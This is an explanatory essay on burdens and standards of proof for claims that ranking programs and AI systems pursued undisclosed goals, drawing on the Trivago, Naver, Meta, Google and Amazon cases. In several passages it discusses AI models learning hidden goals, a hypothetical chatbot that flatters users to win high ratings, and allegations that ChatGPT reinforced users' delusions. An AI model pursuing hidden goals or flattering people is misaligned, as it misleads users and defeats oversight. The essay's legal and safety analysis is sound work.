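# Standards of proof for claims that an AI system pursued an undisclosed goal

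## What has to be proved, and how surely

Software decides which hotel a traveller sees first, which driver gets the next fare and which product tops a shopping page. The companies that run it usually tell the public something about how it chooses, but sometimes a regulator, competitor or customer suspects that it chooses on some other basis. That suspicion is a claim about an undisclosed goal, meaning an outcome that a system's choices tend towards and that the people relying on it were not told about.

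Courts and competition authorities in Australia, the European Union and South Korea have ruled on claims that a system pursued an undisclosed goal, mostly in cases about search rankings and price comparisons. Researchers now make similar claims about general-purpose AI models. Much of the confusion in these disputes arises because people argue about the evidence before agreeing on what it has to prove and how firmly.

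### One accusation, four claims

Take a website that compares hotel prices. In its advertisements the company promises to find the best price. Booking sites pay it a fee whenever a visitor clicks on one of their offers, and the ranking program takes the size of that fee into account when it picks the offer to display in large green type. A visitor books a room for €140. Another booking site, further down the page, had the same room for €120. (The hotel site Trivago lost on broadly similar facts in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020).)

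A claimant who says the site cheated has to split that accusation into at least four, although most people would call it one. The claimant can prove some of them without proving the others.

The first thing to prove is what the company told its users. "Best price" might mean the lowest price on the page, or a good price for that kind of room. Australian judges ask what the company's conduct conveyed to an ordinary or reasonable member of the audience, and only then whether it was misleading. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, judges an advertisement by the overall impression it leaves. If a statement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one, according to the agency's policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983). A seller can also mislead by leaving out information, if that information was needed to keep a statement,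 or a reasonable expectation, from misleading people.

The claimant must also prove how the system chose. "Partly by fee" and "mainly by fee" are different factual claims, and a claimant who alleges the second has to prove that the fee was the main factor, not just one of several.

The difference must also have mattered to users, a requirement lawyers call materiality. The FTC treats information as material if it is likely to affect what a consumer chooses or does. Proving this is almost a formality in a case about prices, but it can decide the outcome in other cases. DigitalToday reported that South Korea's Supreme Court sided with the search company Naver, which had given its own videos extra weight in search results, partly because nobody had proved that viewers took a higher-ranked video to be significantly better.

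The last element is harm. The visitor's €20 loss is easy to calculate. The cheaper booking site's loss is harder to calculate, and harm to competition among booking sites is harder still to establish. How much of this a claimant must prove depends largely on the remedy she seeks. She can often get an order to stop the practice without proving any loss, but she must prove a loss to get compensation.

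### Burden, presumption, admissibility

The burden of proof determines which side loses if a fact stays unproved. Suppose the experts in the hotel case disagree, and the judge cannot tell whether the fees affected the ranking. If the regulator carries the burden, as it did in the Trivago case, the regulator loses.

A tribunal can easily reverse the burden of proof by acting on a harm it merely cannot rule out, which in effect requires the company to prove its innocence. In a separate dispute over Naver's shopping rankings, the Seoul High Court upheld the Korean regulator's order because it could not entirely rule out a danger to competition. The Supreme Court reversed, requiring a specific concern that the conduct itself had caused. This account comes from IFLR's *Naver Shopping Prevails in Supreme Court Appeal Regarding Alleged Search Algorithm Self-Preferencing*, which Naver's lawyers sponsored,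 so it is probably somewhat partisan.

A presumption lets a claimant who proves one fact have a second fact treated as proved. The other side can usually rebut the presumption. For example, the FTC presumes that express claims are material, so a company that advertises the best price will struggle to argue that its customers do not care about price.

Much litigation concerns whether the other side may rebut at all. The EU's General Court faced that question in 2022, in a case about loyalty rebates that the chipmaker Intel had given to computer manufacturers. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, had treated such rebates from a dominant firm as inherently abusive. The court held that the rebates raised "a mere presumption". Once Intel submitted evidence during the Commission's procedure that the rebates could not have shut out competitors, the Commission had to analyse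 whether they could. The Commission has since drafted guidelines containing two kinds of presumption. de Ridder, in *Concepts of Presumptions in the EU Commission's Draft Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses*, reads them as a way to ease the Commission's burden after major setbacks in court.

In consumer law, Article 12 of the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* (2005) allows a court or authority to require a trader to produce evidence that its factual claims are accurate, and to treat the claims as inaccurate if the trader provides too little evidence or none. The court or authority must first consider the trader's legitimate interests and find the requirement appropriate in the circumstances. This power is considerable when only the trader can inspect the ranking program.

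Rules of admissibility govern which evidence the decision-maker may consider, before anyone asks how convincing it is. In the Trivago trial, for example, the company called an economist, Mr Smith, and the regulator objected to his whole report. The judge excluded the passages about competition among comparison sites, because they were not relevant to any issue he had to decide, and some market-research figures, because they were hearsay (statements made outside court and offered as proof of what they assert). He admitted Mr Smith's main theory, that a high fee per click might signal a good offer.

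The judge admitted Mr Smith's theory into evidence but gave it "very little weight". Mr Smith had not used actual data to check whether higher fees went with better offers, and he had not examined the ranking algorithm. The judge accepted that a booking site will bid more when it expects to gain more, but he saw no reason to presume that it therefore has the better offer.

### How sure the decision-maker must be

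The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be before treating a fact as proved. In ordinary civil cases, the fact must be more likely true than not. This standard, which the Australian regulator had to meet, is called the balance of probabilities, or preponderance of the evidence in the United States. It is somewhat flexible, because Australian judges must also consider how serious the allegation is, and will want better evidence to prove a deliberate scheme than a careless slogan.

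Clear and convincing evidence is a US standard between the usual civil standard and the criminal one. American courts require it for some especially serious findings, and it can also apply in a ranking case. If the FTC sues a company for deceptive ranking, it needs to prove its case only by a preponderance of the evidence. But if the company settles under a court order and the FTC later alleges that it broke the order, the FTC needs clear and convincing evidence to have the company held in civil contempt, even though the disputed fact (did fees affect the ranking?) may be the same.

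In criminal cases the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and usually a guilty state of mind as well. A criminal case can therefore fail even when a regulator has already penalized the same conduct. In 2020 the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) fined the company behind the food-delivery app Yogiyo for making restaurants promise not to sell more cheaply elsewhere. Prosecutors then brought criminal charges over the same promise. The courts found it difficult to conclude that the defendants had the necessary intent, and the Supreme Court agreed in February 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025*. The rulings don't contradict each other, because the prosecutors had to prove more than the KFTC did, and to a higher standard.

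In competition cases, the EU courts require the European Commission to produce evidence precise and consistent enough to support a firm conviction that the infringement took place. The company gets the benefit of any remaining doubt. The judges apply this test to the evidence as a whole, so individual documents need not meet it on their own.

That standard is probably higher than the balance of probabilities, but it is doubtful whether it corresponds to a particular probability at all. Most EU countries have civil-law systems, in which judges ask whether the evidence persuades them and do not start from a fixed degree of probability. In merger control, by contrast, the Commission need only show that harm to competition is "more likely than not" to block a merger, or the reverse to clear it, according to an EU Court of Justice ruling quoted by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis. The lower court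 had made an error of law by requiring more. One plausible reason for the difference is that a merger decision is a forecast, while an infringement decision accuses someone of wrongdoing.

### Finding a fact and reviewing a decision

The judge in the Trivago case heard the experts and decided for himself how the ranking worked. In many of the best-known rulings on algorithms, a regulator has already investigated and made a decision, the company has challenged it, and the court decides whether to uphold it.

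In this sort of judicial review, the court closely examines the parts of the regulator's reasoning that the company chose to challenge, as *Judicial review & burden of proof in unilateral practice cases* (2021) explains. Other parts may therefore stand without any judge having tested them. But the regulator's original decision typically rests on much fuller evidence than private litigants can assemble, so a finding that survives a determined challenge deserves considerable weight.

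When a regulator loses in court, the ruling also establishes less than headlines suggest. In the Intel case, the General Court found that the Commission had started from a wrong legal premise, then examined whether the Commission's analysis of the rebates could stand anyway. It concluded that the analysis could not stand and annulled the fine. The Court of Justice upheld that result in 2024. Neither ruling was a finding that the rebates were harmless. In the Naver shopping case, the Supreme Court only sent the matter back to the lower court.

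### What five bodies of law require

The hotel site could face quite different cases depending on where it operates and on who brings the claim.

| Law | What the claimant must show | Effect on users or the market | Is intent required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: section 5 of the FTC Act (deception) | A statement, omission or practice likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a material point | Likely effect on choices; no actual injury | No, though evidence of intent can help to establish materiality |
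| Australia: Australian Consumer Law, section 18 | Conduct with a tendency to lead ordinary or reasonable consumers into error | No actual deception | No |
| EU: Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | False or deceptive information, or a material omission | Likely effect on the average consumer's decision; none for undisclosed paid ranking | No, for an order to stop |
| EU: abuse of dominance (Article 102 of the EU treaty) | A dominant position, and conduct that departs from competition on the merits | Capability of restricting competition | No, but an exclusionary strategy is relevant |
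| Korea: abuse of dominance (Article 5 of the fair-trade act) | A dominant position and unfair conduct, such as unjust discrimination | Specific concern about harm to competition | Yes: a purpose of maintaining or strengthening a monopoly |
| Korea: deceptive inducement of customers (Article 45 of the same act) | Deception that draws a competitor's customers | Potential to mislead customers; no dominance | In principle no for the regulator's sanctions; yes for a conviction |

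The EU rule on paid ranking addresses the hotel case most directly. A company breaks the rule if it provides search results without clearly disclosing paid advertisements or payments made specifically to get a higher ranking. *Directive (EU) 2019/2161 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) added this to a blacklist of practices that count as unfair in all circumstances, so the claimant doesn't have to prove materiality. The Dutch consumer regulator, ACM, warns businesses against the same practice in its *Rules regarding the ranking of search results*.

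The word "specifically" leaves room for argument, though. A lawyer for the hotel site would say that booking sites pay for clicks and that a better position is a by-product. The claimant would answer that the program turns those payments into a better position. That is a claim about how the system works, and it needs separate evidence.

If that argument fails, the fallback is the same 2019 amendment's requirement that the company provide, as material information, the main parameters that determine a ranking and their relative importance. This duty covers sites where consumers search for products from different traders, but not general online search engines.

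In the US, the FTC's test for deception has been stable for decades. Two commissioners dissented from the 1983 statement, but the FTC (2016) restated the test when it dealt with advertisements in deceptive formats. The agency need not prove actual injury, as ANA (2025), the American advertisers' association, notes in a legal outline. Intent is not an element of deception either, but evidence of it, such as an incriminating email, is almost always useful. If a seller meant to imply something, the FTC infers that the implied claim was material. It also presumes that a consumer's interpretation was reasonable if the seller intended it.

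EU abuse-of-dominance law also treats intent as evidence but does not require it. The General Court listed five things the Commission must examine in a rebate case once the company has contested the effects: how dominant the firm is, how much of the market the practice covers, the conditions attached to the rebates, their duration and amount, and whether the firm had a strategy to exclude equally efficient competitors.

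Korea is unusual in requiring the regulator to prove two things separately to show abusive discrimination by a dominant firm. According to Asia Business Daily's *'Naver Search Manipulation' 26.63 Billion Won Fine Back to Square One*, these are an intention to maintain or strengthen a monopoly and an objective concern about harm to competition. The regulator cannot infer the concern about harm from the intention alone. Courts can sometimes infer the intention from conduct, and Wolters Kluwer notes that Korean courts have inferred it from the form of the arrangement in exclusive dealing cases. The Supreme Court was stricter in the Naver shopping case. It held that Naver's study of how algorithm changes would affect what users saw was normal business activity and did not prove intention.

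Other Korean statutes require the regulator to prove less. In a case about Kakao, an internet company that had not properly told subscribers they could cancel early, a court held that liability under the e-commerce law did not require intent to obstruct them, according to Chambers' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025).

A "No" in the last column of the table means that the claimant need not prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, but she may still have to prove a purpose if the company misdescribed its purpose. EU law explicitly covers misleading consumers about "the motives for the commercial practice" and misleading them by failing to identify its commercial intent. The FTC has found deception where a sales representative misrepresented why he was making contact. If the hotel site had promised that its ranking served only travellers, a claimant in either Australia or Korea would have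 to show whom it did serve.

### Three things that "goal" can mean

It is hard to say whom or what a ranking program serves, because people tend to confuse three meanings of "goal". The first is what the company intended. The second is the objective function, the quantity that engineers wrote or trained the program to maximise or minimise. The third is the learned goal, the outcome that the trained system's behaviour actually tends towards. Calling this outcome a goal does not imply that the program wants anything.

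All three can differ, as an invented example shows. Suppose the hotel site's owner also owns a booking site. The hotel site's managers sincerely want visitors to get the best deal, and tell the engineers so. The engineers cannot measure "best deal", so they train the ranking program to maximise the number of bookings recorded after a click.

Out of every 1,000 visitors who go to an independent booking site, 100 book a room, but only 60 of those bookings are recorded because privacy settings block the tracking of the rest. Out of every 1,000 who go to the owner's site, 80 book, and all 80 bookings are recorded because the two businesses share a database. The program trained on these records learns to put the owner's site first, although visitors are more likely to book with the independent one.

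A year later, somebody repairs the tracking. The records then show 100 bookings for the independent site and 80 for the owner's, so a program that maximised recorded bookings would put the independent site on top. Nobody retrains this program, and it keeps favouring the owner's site.

The company intended to give people good deals, the objective function was recorded bookings, and the learned goal is to send people to the owner's site. An investigator who read the managers' emails would find nothing wrong. One who read the training code would see a neutral-looking quantity and no mention of the owner's site. Only someone who studied the rankings would notice that they favor the owner's site. Each investigator's report would be accurate, but it would not justify the conclusions of the other two.

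There can also be incriminating intent without any effect on the system's behaviour. For example, a manager might write "push our own site" and an engineer might add a bonus to the site's score that is too small to change any ranking.

These differences can determine who wins. In the example, an Australian regulator could win from the rankings alone, because the company promised the best deal, the program delivered something else, and good faith is no defence. A Korean regulator alleging abuse of dominance would lose, because the managers' purpose was not to strengthen a monopoly. Its case would improve once a manager had read a report about the tilt and chosen to leave it alone. The EU duty to disclose the main ranking parameters might achieve very little, because an engineer who answered honestly from the code would name recorded bookings and could not disclose a preference for the owner's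 site that she did not know about.

Learned goals are also the hardest of the three to identify, because the same behaviour can fit more than one. The program may have learned to favour the owner's site, or to favour any site that runs the same booking software. If no other site runs that software, past rankings cannot distinguish the two, no matter how many the investigator has. She would need to add an independent site with the same software and see where the program ranks it. With a ranking program, she can at least list the likely explanations and test them one at a time. A general-purpose AI model acts in far more varied situations, and the list of goals that would fit its record so far has no obvious end.

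## Company documents, source code and testimony

An investigator who cannot tell from the rankings why a program favours one site can look at what its developers wrote to each other before anyone sued. Investigators usually prove a hidden purpose this way, because an outsider can often show that a system favours somebody but rarely that anyone intended it to.

Companies also find it easier to dispute outsiders' evidence than their own. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters*, social media companies could dispute independent researchers' findings because the researchers have lacked access to the platforms' internal data. A company can hardly raise that objection to its own team's research.

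In US civil cases, a claimant gets most evidence from inside a company through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial. A design document records what a feature was for, but only according to the engineer who wanted it approved and may have oversold it. The record of a launch review shows who approved the feature and what they knew at the time. Experiment results are often the most useful, because companies routinely test a change on a random share of users and compare them with everyone else. The comparison measures the effect of the change, and once a manager has read it, the company can't plausibly claim ignorance. Staff messages are more candid, but a message may reflect one annoyed employee's opinion rather than a company decision.

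Source code can establish what a program does with a given input, such as whether a ranking uses a booking site's fee at all. Occasionally it also reveals the purpose. Volkswagen's diesel software contained instructions for recognising an emissions test, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for how the company used them. Much of a trained program's behaviour, though, comes from training and isn't written in the code. Someone usually has to explain how the parts of the system work together, and a company can decline to call the people who could do so as witnesses, as Trivago did.

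### Google's advertising auctions

When a web page loads, an auction determines which advertisement appears. Google runs an exchange that holds these auctions, and it also runs Google Ads, which many advertisers use to bid in them. Texas and other states sued Google in 2020, and one of their allegations concerns a programme that Google's staff called Project Bernanke.

Until 2019 Google described its exchange as running second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The states allege that Bernanke secretly changed this from 2013. In a hypothetical example that ignores Google's ordinary fees, two advertisers who use Google Ads bid $10 and $8, and a third, who uses a rival tool, bids $5. In a second-price auction, the winner pays $8, which goes to the publisher of the web page. According to the states, Google would hold back the $8 bid, so the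 publisher would receive only $5. The winner would still pay $8, and the other $3 would go into a pool.

Google could then spend the pool in another auction. Suppose a Google Ads customer bids $6 and a rival tool's customer bids $7. Google raises its own customer's bid above $7, wins, and covers the difference from the pool. The publisher in the earlier auction sees a plausible price, and the rival tool's operator in the later one sees that somebody outbid its customer. The states' case depends heavily on Google's records because neither company could easily have worked out the scheme from its own.

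In its 2021 answer to the complaint, Google acknowledged that the programme existed and that it had not told publishers the details. Google denied doing anything improper and compared its use of bidding data to that of other buying tools. The states still have to prove how the programme worked, that it made Google's statements to its customers misleading, and, for their antitrust claims, that it harmed competition.

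No court has made those findings in the states' case. In 2022 Judge P. Kevin Castel let much of it proceed, including the allegation that Google may have competed unfairly through Bernanke, and dismissed a claim that Google had colluded with Facebook, The Verge reported. But on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. After the case moved to Texas, Judge Sean Jordan also refused to dismiss it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Loses Bid to Dismiss Texas’ Ad Market Antitrust Suit* (2025). He later ruled that 15 states could take deceptive-practice claims to a jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Must Face Jury on State Ad-Tech Antitrust Claims* (2025).

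The judge postponed the jury trial in Texas until a final judgment in the federal government's similar case in Virginia (Berg, 2025, *Google Gets AGs' Ad Tech Trial Delayed In Texas*). In September 2026 the Virginia court ordered Google to change its conduct, including by integrating its products more closely with rivals' products (Department of Justice, 2026). It did not make Google sell its exchange or open-source the auction logic in its tool for publishers (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). Outsiders who want to check that logic will therefore probably still need a lawsuit or Google's cooperation.

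It is also somewhat unclear who will press the Texas case. *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, is leaving office and that his elected successor intends to review all of his lawsuits.

### Amazon's Project Nessie

Amazon acknowledges that it built a pricing algorithm called Project Nessie but disputes the FTC's account of its purpose. The FTC's 2023 complaint alleges that Nessie predicted which products other online shops would reprice if Amazon raised its own price, and that Amazon raised the price of those products and kept it up once the other shops had followed. The FTC alleges that this cost American households more than a billion dollars. Amazon replies that it built Nessie to stop its automatic price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, that the project didn't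 work as intended, and that it scrapped the project years ago.

Reading the code might not settle what Nessie was for, because a program that predicts whether rivals will follow a price increase could be used either to end a ruinous price war or to make everyone's customers pay more. How Amazon's managers used the program should be better evidence. The FTC alleges that they switched Nessie off during the Prime Day sale and the holiday season, when shoppers and journalists were watching more closely, and switched it back on afterwards. If Nessie was meant to stop prices from falling too far, it seems odd to switch it off during big sales. That inference depends on the dates being accurate, however, and Amazon may have another explanation for them.

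The FTC pleads the Nessie claim as an unfair method of competition, not as deception, so it doesn't have to prove that Amazon told shoppers anything false. Secrecy still matters as evidence, because managers who hide a program when people are looking may suspect that people would object to it. Judge John Chun let the Nessie claim proceed in 2024. The trial had not yet started in September 2026, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, so the Nessie claim too remains an allegation.

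### New Mexico's case against Meta

New Mexico has got much further against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. According to a summary by the New Mexico Department of Justice, the state's December 2023 lawsuit alleged that Meta had presented its platforms as safe for children despite repeated warnings from employees and outside experts. It also alleged that Meta's recommendation systems steered children towards predatory adults.

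A jury heard the consumer-protection claims first, in February and March 2026. It found that Meta had knowingly violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act, as Washington Examiner's *Meta ordered to pay $375 million for harming children in New Mexico* (2026) reported. To count the violations, the jurors had to decide how many people under 18 in the state had used the platform but would have stayed away if they had been properly informed of the risks. They decided on 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in all.

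In its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the New Mexico First Judicial District Court then ruled, without a jury, that the platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the general public shares. The court ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for prevention and treatment.

Much of the ruling rests on Meta's own files. In a presentation from May 2020, staff drew arrows from fewer notifications to fewer sessions to less time spent. The presentation also described how teenagers' immature brains make them vulnerable to novelty and reward. By August 2022, staff were reporting that 18.3 per cent of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week behaved in ways associated with problematic use. In June 2023, they wrote that "engagement terms" especially drove the ranking of what teenagers saw. Witnesses also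 described an internal report from 2018 that treated features such as autoplay and endless scrolling as "addictive-like".

The state needed a witness to connect these papers with the algorithm. Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on social media algorithms, testified that these algorithms rank items by goals that their developers set. He added that Meta could have chosen differently, for instance by giving more weight to safety, asking users more often what they value, or measuring value over a longer period. The alternatives matter because a metric is much weaker evidence of a company's purpose if the company had no practical alternative. The judge found that Meta had knowingly designed its platforms to maximise engagement, including in ways that harm teenagers, and described optimising engagement as their "purpose and effect".

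According to one document, Meta staff examined inappropriate interactions with children on Instagram in June 2019 and found that 26 per cent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. Instagram could produce this result without anyone writing a rule for it. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineering director, explained that the product is very good at connecting people with their interests, including when the interest is little girls. In the terms of the hotel example, engagement was the objective function, and the trained system tended to put these adults in touch with children. Meta may not have foreseen this, but once its staff had measured it, the company could no longer say that it didn't know.

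The judge's remedy prohibits the outcome. Meta may not recommend the account of anyone under 18 to an adult who has no connection with it, whatever the algorithm predicts about engagement. The judge did not order changes to autoplay or infinite scrolling, partly because changing them for one company might make it less competitive, and partly because industry-wide rules are a matter for legislators and the executive.

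The judge found that Meta had inadequately disclosed the risk to young users. Engagement itself can hardly be called a secret goal, since most adults know that social media companies want their attention. Meta publishes reports on how common violations of its rules are, but users could not easily find them, and they measured only the violations Meta detected. The case shows how a claimant can infer a company's purpose from an objective function, but the deception concerned what Meta had said and left out about the consequences.

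The findings are not all equally secure. Meta's experts argued that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health harms, and the judge preferred experts who considered the evidence as a whole. An appeal court might take a different view of the causation, or of the law of nuisance, without doubting that Meta optimised for engagement. Meta has said it will appeal, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court over child* (2026). (New Mexico has also won a $25 billion judgment in a different case, about what Meta told Facebook users on privacy, misinformation and other matters. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, covers that one.)

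### From the objective function to the company's purpose

Courts can't observe intentions, so they infer them from outward signs, such as what a person did, knew, and could expect to happen. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a similar approach to AI systems. Although they don't believe that software has a guilty mind, they use a system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its predictive processing as a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. They aim to identify the human choices that shaped the system and to divide responsibility among the developers, the companies that adapted or deployed it, and its users.

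An imaginary program called CreatorBot illustrates the problem. A user asks it for a report on market trends, and it launches many subordinate programs that copy protected material on a huge scale. Nobody told it to copy anything. The user's request was lawful and general, the developer can say it made a general-purpose tool, and the programs themselves can't be sued. If liability requires a human who intended the copying, there may be nobody to hold liable.

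An objective function seems to be one of the best outward signs of what a company intended. The company chooses it deliberately, pays engineers to improve the score, and often judges new features by it. If the hotel site had trained its ranking program to maximise fees, a manager who testified that fees were never meant to matter would need a strong explanation for that choice.

A trained system may pursue a goal its developer did not intend. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that AI systems already pursue goals that differ from those of their creators and users. These goals emerge from initial training on large amounts of data, later training with rewards, the developer's instructions, users' requests and accumulated memories, and no human fully controls or observes this mixture. For example, a developer might reward a chatbot for answers that users rate highly.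 With the same training code, the chatbot could learn to be useful, to flatter people, or to do whichever gets a better rating from each user.

Despite this objection, the objective function still has some value as evidence. It shows what the company chose to reward, which is a fair basis for inferring what the company wanted. It is weaker evidence of what the system learned, especially if the training had many stages.

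Mukherjee and Chang could reply that their framework looks at how a system operates as well as what its developers wrote down. That would help to detect a learned goal, but it makes it harder to attribute the goal to the company. If the chatbot plainly flatters people but nobody at the company knew, its goal-directedness is a poor proxy for anyone's intent. Treating it as the company's intent would assume the fact in dispute.

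The company can be held responsible without that assumption. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose holding the people behind AI systems to objective standards of behaviour, such as reasonable care. A court would ask what a careful developer would have tested for, and whether this one did. Internal documents are just as useful here, but gaps in them also count as evidence. A company that avoids incriminating test results by never running the tests will struggle to rebut a claim that it was careless, even though it has a good defence to a claim that it knew.

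New Mexico's consumer law already goes partway toward a care standard. In *Stevenson v Louis Dreyfus Corp.* (1991), the state's Supreme Court held that a person knowingly makes a misleading statement if he was aware, or with reasonable diligence should have been aware, that it was misleading. (Civil penalties also require the violation to be wilful.) A care standard is limited by what tests can find. If no reasonable test would have exposed the learned goal, the developer was not careless, and the person harmed loses the case.

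A stricter approach attributes the system's conduct to the company regardless of what the company knew, much as an employer is liable for what employees do in the course of their work. Mukherjee and Chang point out that Roman law already held a master fully liable for a transaction he had ordered his slave to make, but otherwise only up to the value of the fund he had given the slave to manage. Modern consumer law often reaches a similar result more simply, by not requiring intent.

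Arbel and colleagues agree that the law must tie each action of an AI system to a human or company, but they doubt that this will be enough once systems act for long periods with little supervision. They propose that AI systems run a new kind of legal entity, owned by humans and holding assets that a court could seize. Their theory is that systems which need those assets for their own goals would then avoid breaking the law. This rather speculative proposal is about deterrence and would not help a tribunal find out what a system's goal was.

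A company's failure to take reasonable care supports a finding of negligence, and attributing an AI system's conduct to the company supports a finding that it must answer for that conduct. Neither proves that the company pursued a hidden goal. This matters when a statute requires a purpose, as Korean law does for abuse of dominance. If a court treated a tendency the system had learned as the company's purpose, it would in effect remove that requirement from the statute.

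### Pleading deception against an AI developer

Claimants against AI developers can avoid most of this difficulty by making a different claim. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press's October 2026 article *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. The states have yet to prove their allegations.

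Like New Mexico, the states compare what the company told the public about safety with what the product did, and argue that the difference mattered to the people who relied on it. They don't need to identify ChatGPT's goal if they can prove that it reinforced a user's delusion and that OpenAI's statements would have led an ordinary parent to expect otherwise. They also don't need to show whether the behaviour came from a reward for pleasing users, imitation of human writing, or something that OpenAI's own researchers can't explain.

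Internal documents would still strengthen such a case. The equivalent of Meta's 2019 study would be a test result, circulated before the company made its safety claims, showing that the model had behaved this way. It would show that the company knew about the behavior, and it could increase the penalty.

A claim that OpenAI had concealed a goal would require more. To prove that the company secretly trained ChatGPT to keep people talking, for example, a state would need records of what the training rewarded and a public statement that those records contradicted. If the model had picked up the goal in training without anyone at the company noticing, no company document would describe it, and the state would have to infer the goal from what the model did.

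## Reconstructing a decision rule from recorded choices

Inferring a system's goal from its behaviour is easiest when the system repeatedly makes one kind of choice and someone keeps records, as with Trivago's website. For every hotel in a search result, a program chose one booking site's offer to display in large green type, and Trivago had data on the losing offers. At the trial in September 2019, experts for both sides used these data to work out why the program chose the offers it did.

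### The green offer

The Federal Court of Australia examined Trivago's conduct between December 2016 and September 2019. Booking sites bid a fee for each click, owed whether or not the visitor booked a room, and Trivago left out any offer whose fee fell below a minimum. The regulator argued that visitors would take the offer shown in green to be the cheapest for that hotel, or better in some other way. It alleged that this was untrue and that Trivago chose the offer mainly by the fee. Trivago replied that price counted for more than the fee.

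Most visitors seem to have looked no further than the green offer. Over 13 months, visitors clicked on a green offer in about 20 million sessions, while the full list of other deals appeared in fewer than 5 million.

Trivago supplied records of listings in four capital cities on one date in each of December 2017, January 2018 and April 2018. The regulator's expert was Victor Bajanov, of the analytics firm Quantium, and Trivago's was David Parkes, a Harvard professor. Both could consult the program's code and written descriptions of it. At first Bajanov did not have some of the weights, the numbers that set how strongly each input counts, so he estimated them from the data, while Parkes had the real ones. The judge thought this difference mattered little.

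The experts agreed on how the program worked. It scored each offer using the offer's price, its fee and several other quantities, and put the highest-scoring offer on top. Before using the fee, the program multiplied it by a "priority modifier", which Parkes described as a kind of quality adjustment.

They also agreed on the results. The green offer was the cheapest in only 33.2% of listings. It was within 1% of the cheapest price in 63.1% of listings and within 10% in 88.7%, but more than 10% above it in roughly one listing in nine. When the green offer was not the cheapest, it carried a higher fee than the cheapest offer 95.9% of the time.

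### Two measures of importance

The experts disagreed about how much each factor mattered. Bajanov first varied the inputs to his reconstruction of the score and found that price influenced it most. But he thought the score was the wrong thing to study, because most offers never come close to winning. He compared it to sprinting. Age may explain much of the variation in how fast people run 100 metres, but it is less useful for predicting who will win a race, since most people are too slow to have a chance.

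He therefore trained a second model to predict which offers won, using the recorded inputs and outcome for each offer. He used gradient boosting, a common method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. He then measured how much each input contributed to the predictions. The fee accounted for 52.9% to 59.2% of the total, depending on the date, and price for about 1%.

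Parkes called this use of the model "critically flawed". He used Trivago's actual scoring program, changed the inputs to the recorded offers, and observed how this affected which offer won. By his figures, price accounted for between 45.5% and 60.0% of the importance, the fee for between 33.8% and 44.8%, and the priority modifier for the rest.

He explained the disagreement with an analogy about flats near his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Renters there care so much about rent that nobody visits an overpriced flat, so landlords all charge about the same. An analyst who looked only at which flats people chose might wrongly conclude that natural light mattered much more than rent.

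Both experts could be right. Suppose, for example, that a program scores each offer as twice its payment minus its price.

| Offer | Price | Payment | Score | Score if nobody paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | −98 | −100 |
| B | 101 | 3 | −95 | −101 |

B wins, although it is dearer, and it wins because of its payment. If nobody paid, A would win.

Raising B's price by 10% lowers its score by 10.1 points, which makes B lose, while cutting its payment by 10% lowers the score by only 0.6 points, and B still wins. By this measure, price matters about 17 times as much as payment. But in thousands of similar records where prices barely differ and payments differ a lot, payment would predict the winner far better than price.

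Bajanov's figures measure predictive importance, or how much an input helps explain the program's choices. Parkes's figures measure interventional importance, or how much the outcome changes when somebody changes the input. In the example, price determines which offers are in contention (a site charging 120 would have to pay more than 12.5 to beat B), and payment determines which of them wins.

Interventional importance also depends on the size of the change. A and B differ by 1 in price and by 2 in payment. Changing B's price by 1 moves its score by 1 point, while changing its payment by 2 moves the score by 4, so payment now looks four times as important as price. A court can therefore learn very little from a percentage of "importance" until somebody explains which changes it covers.

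### Why the judge did not need to choose

The judge declined to say which method was better. The experts had agreed that each was valid for its own question, and he thought the answers to both questions might help him.

The regulator could also win on either set of figures. Even on Parkes's figures, the fee was a very significant factor, and many visitors would not have realised that booking sites paid Trivago. To show that the green display was misleading, the regulator had to prove that the offer was often neither the cheapest nor better in some other way. The experts agreed that it was not the cheapest in two-thirds of listings. They also agreed that the program used no feature of the offer except its price, so it could not have directly favoured offers with free breakfasts or larger beds.

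Three judges of the Federal Court of Australia dismissed Trivago's appeal in *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020). Trivago had argued that the regulator alleged, but failed to prove, that selection was based "primarily" on the fee. But the regulator had also alleged that the program gave significant weight to the fee, and the judges held that the regulator had proved this. It did not need to prove the stronger claim to show that visitors were misled.

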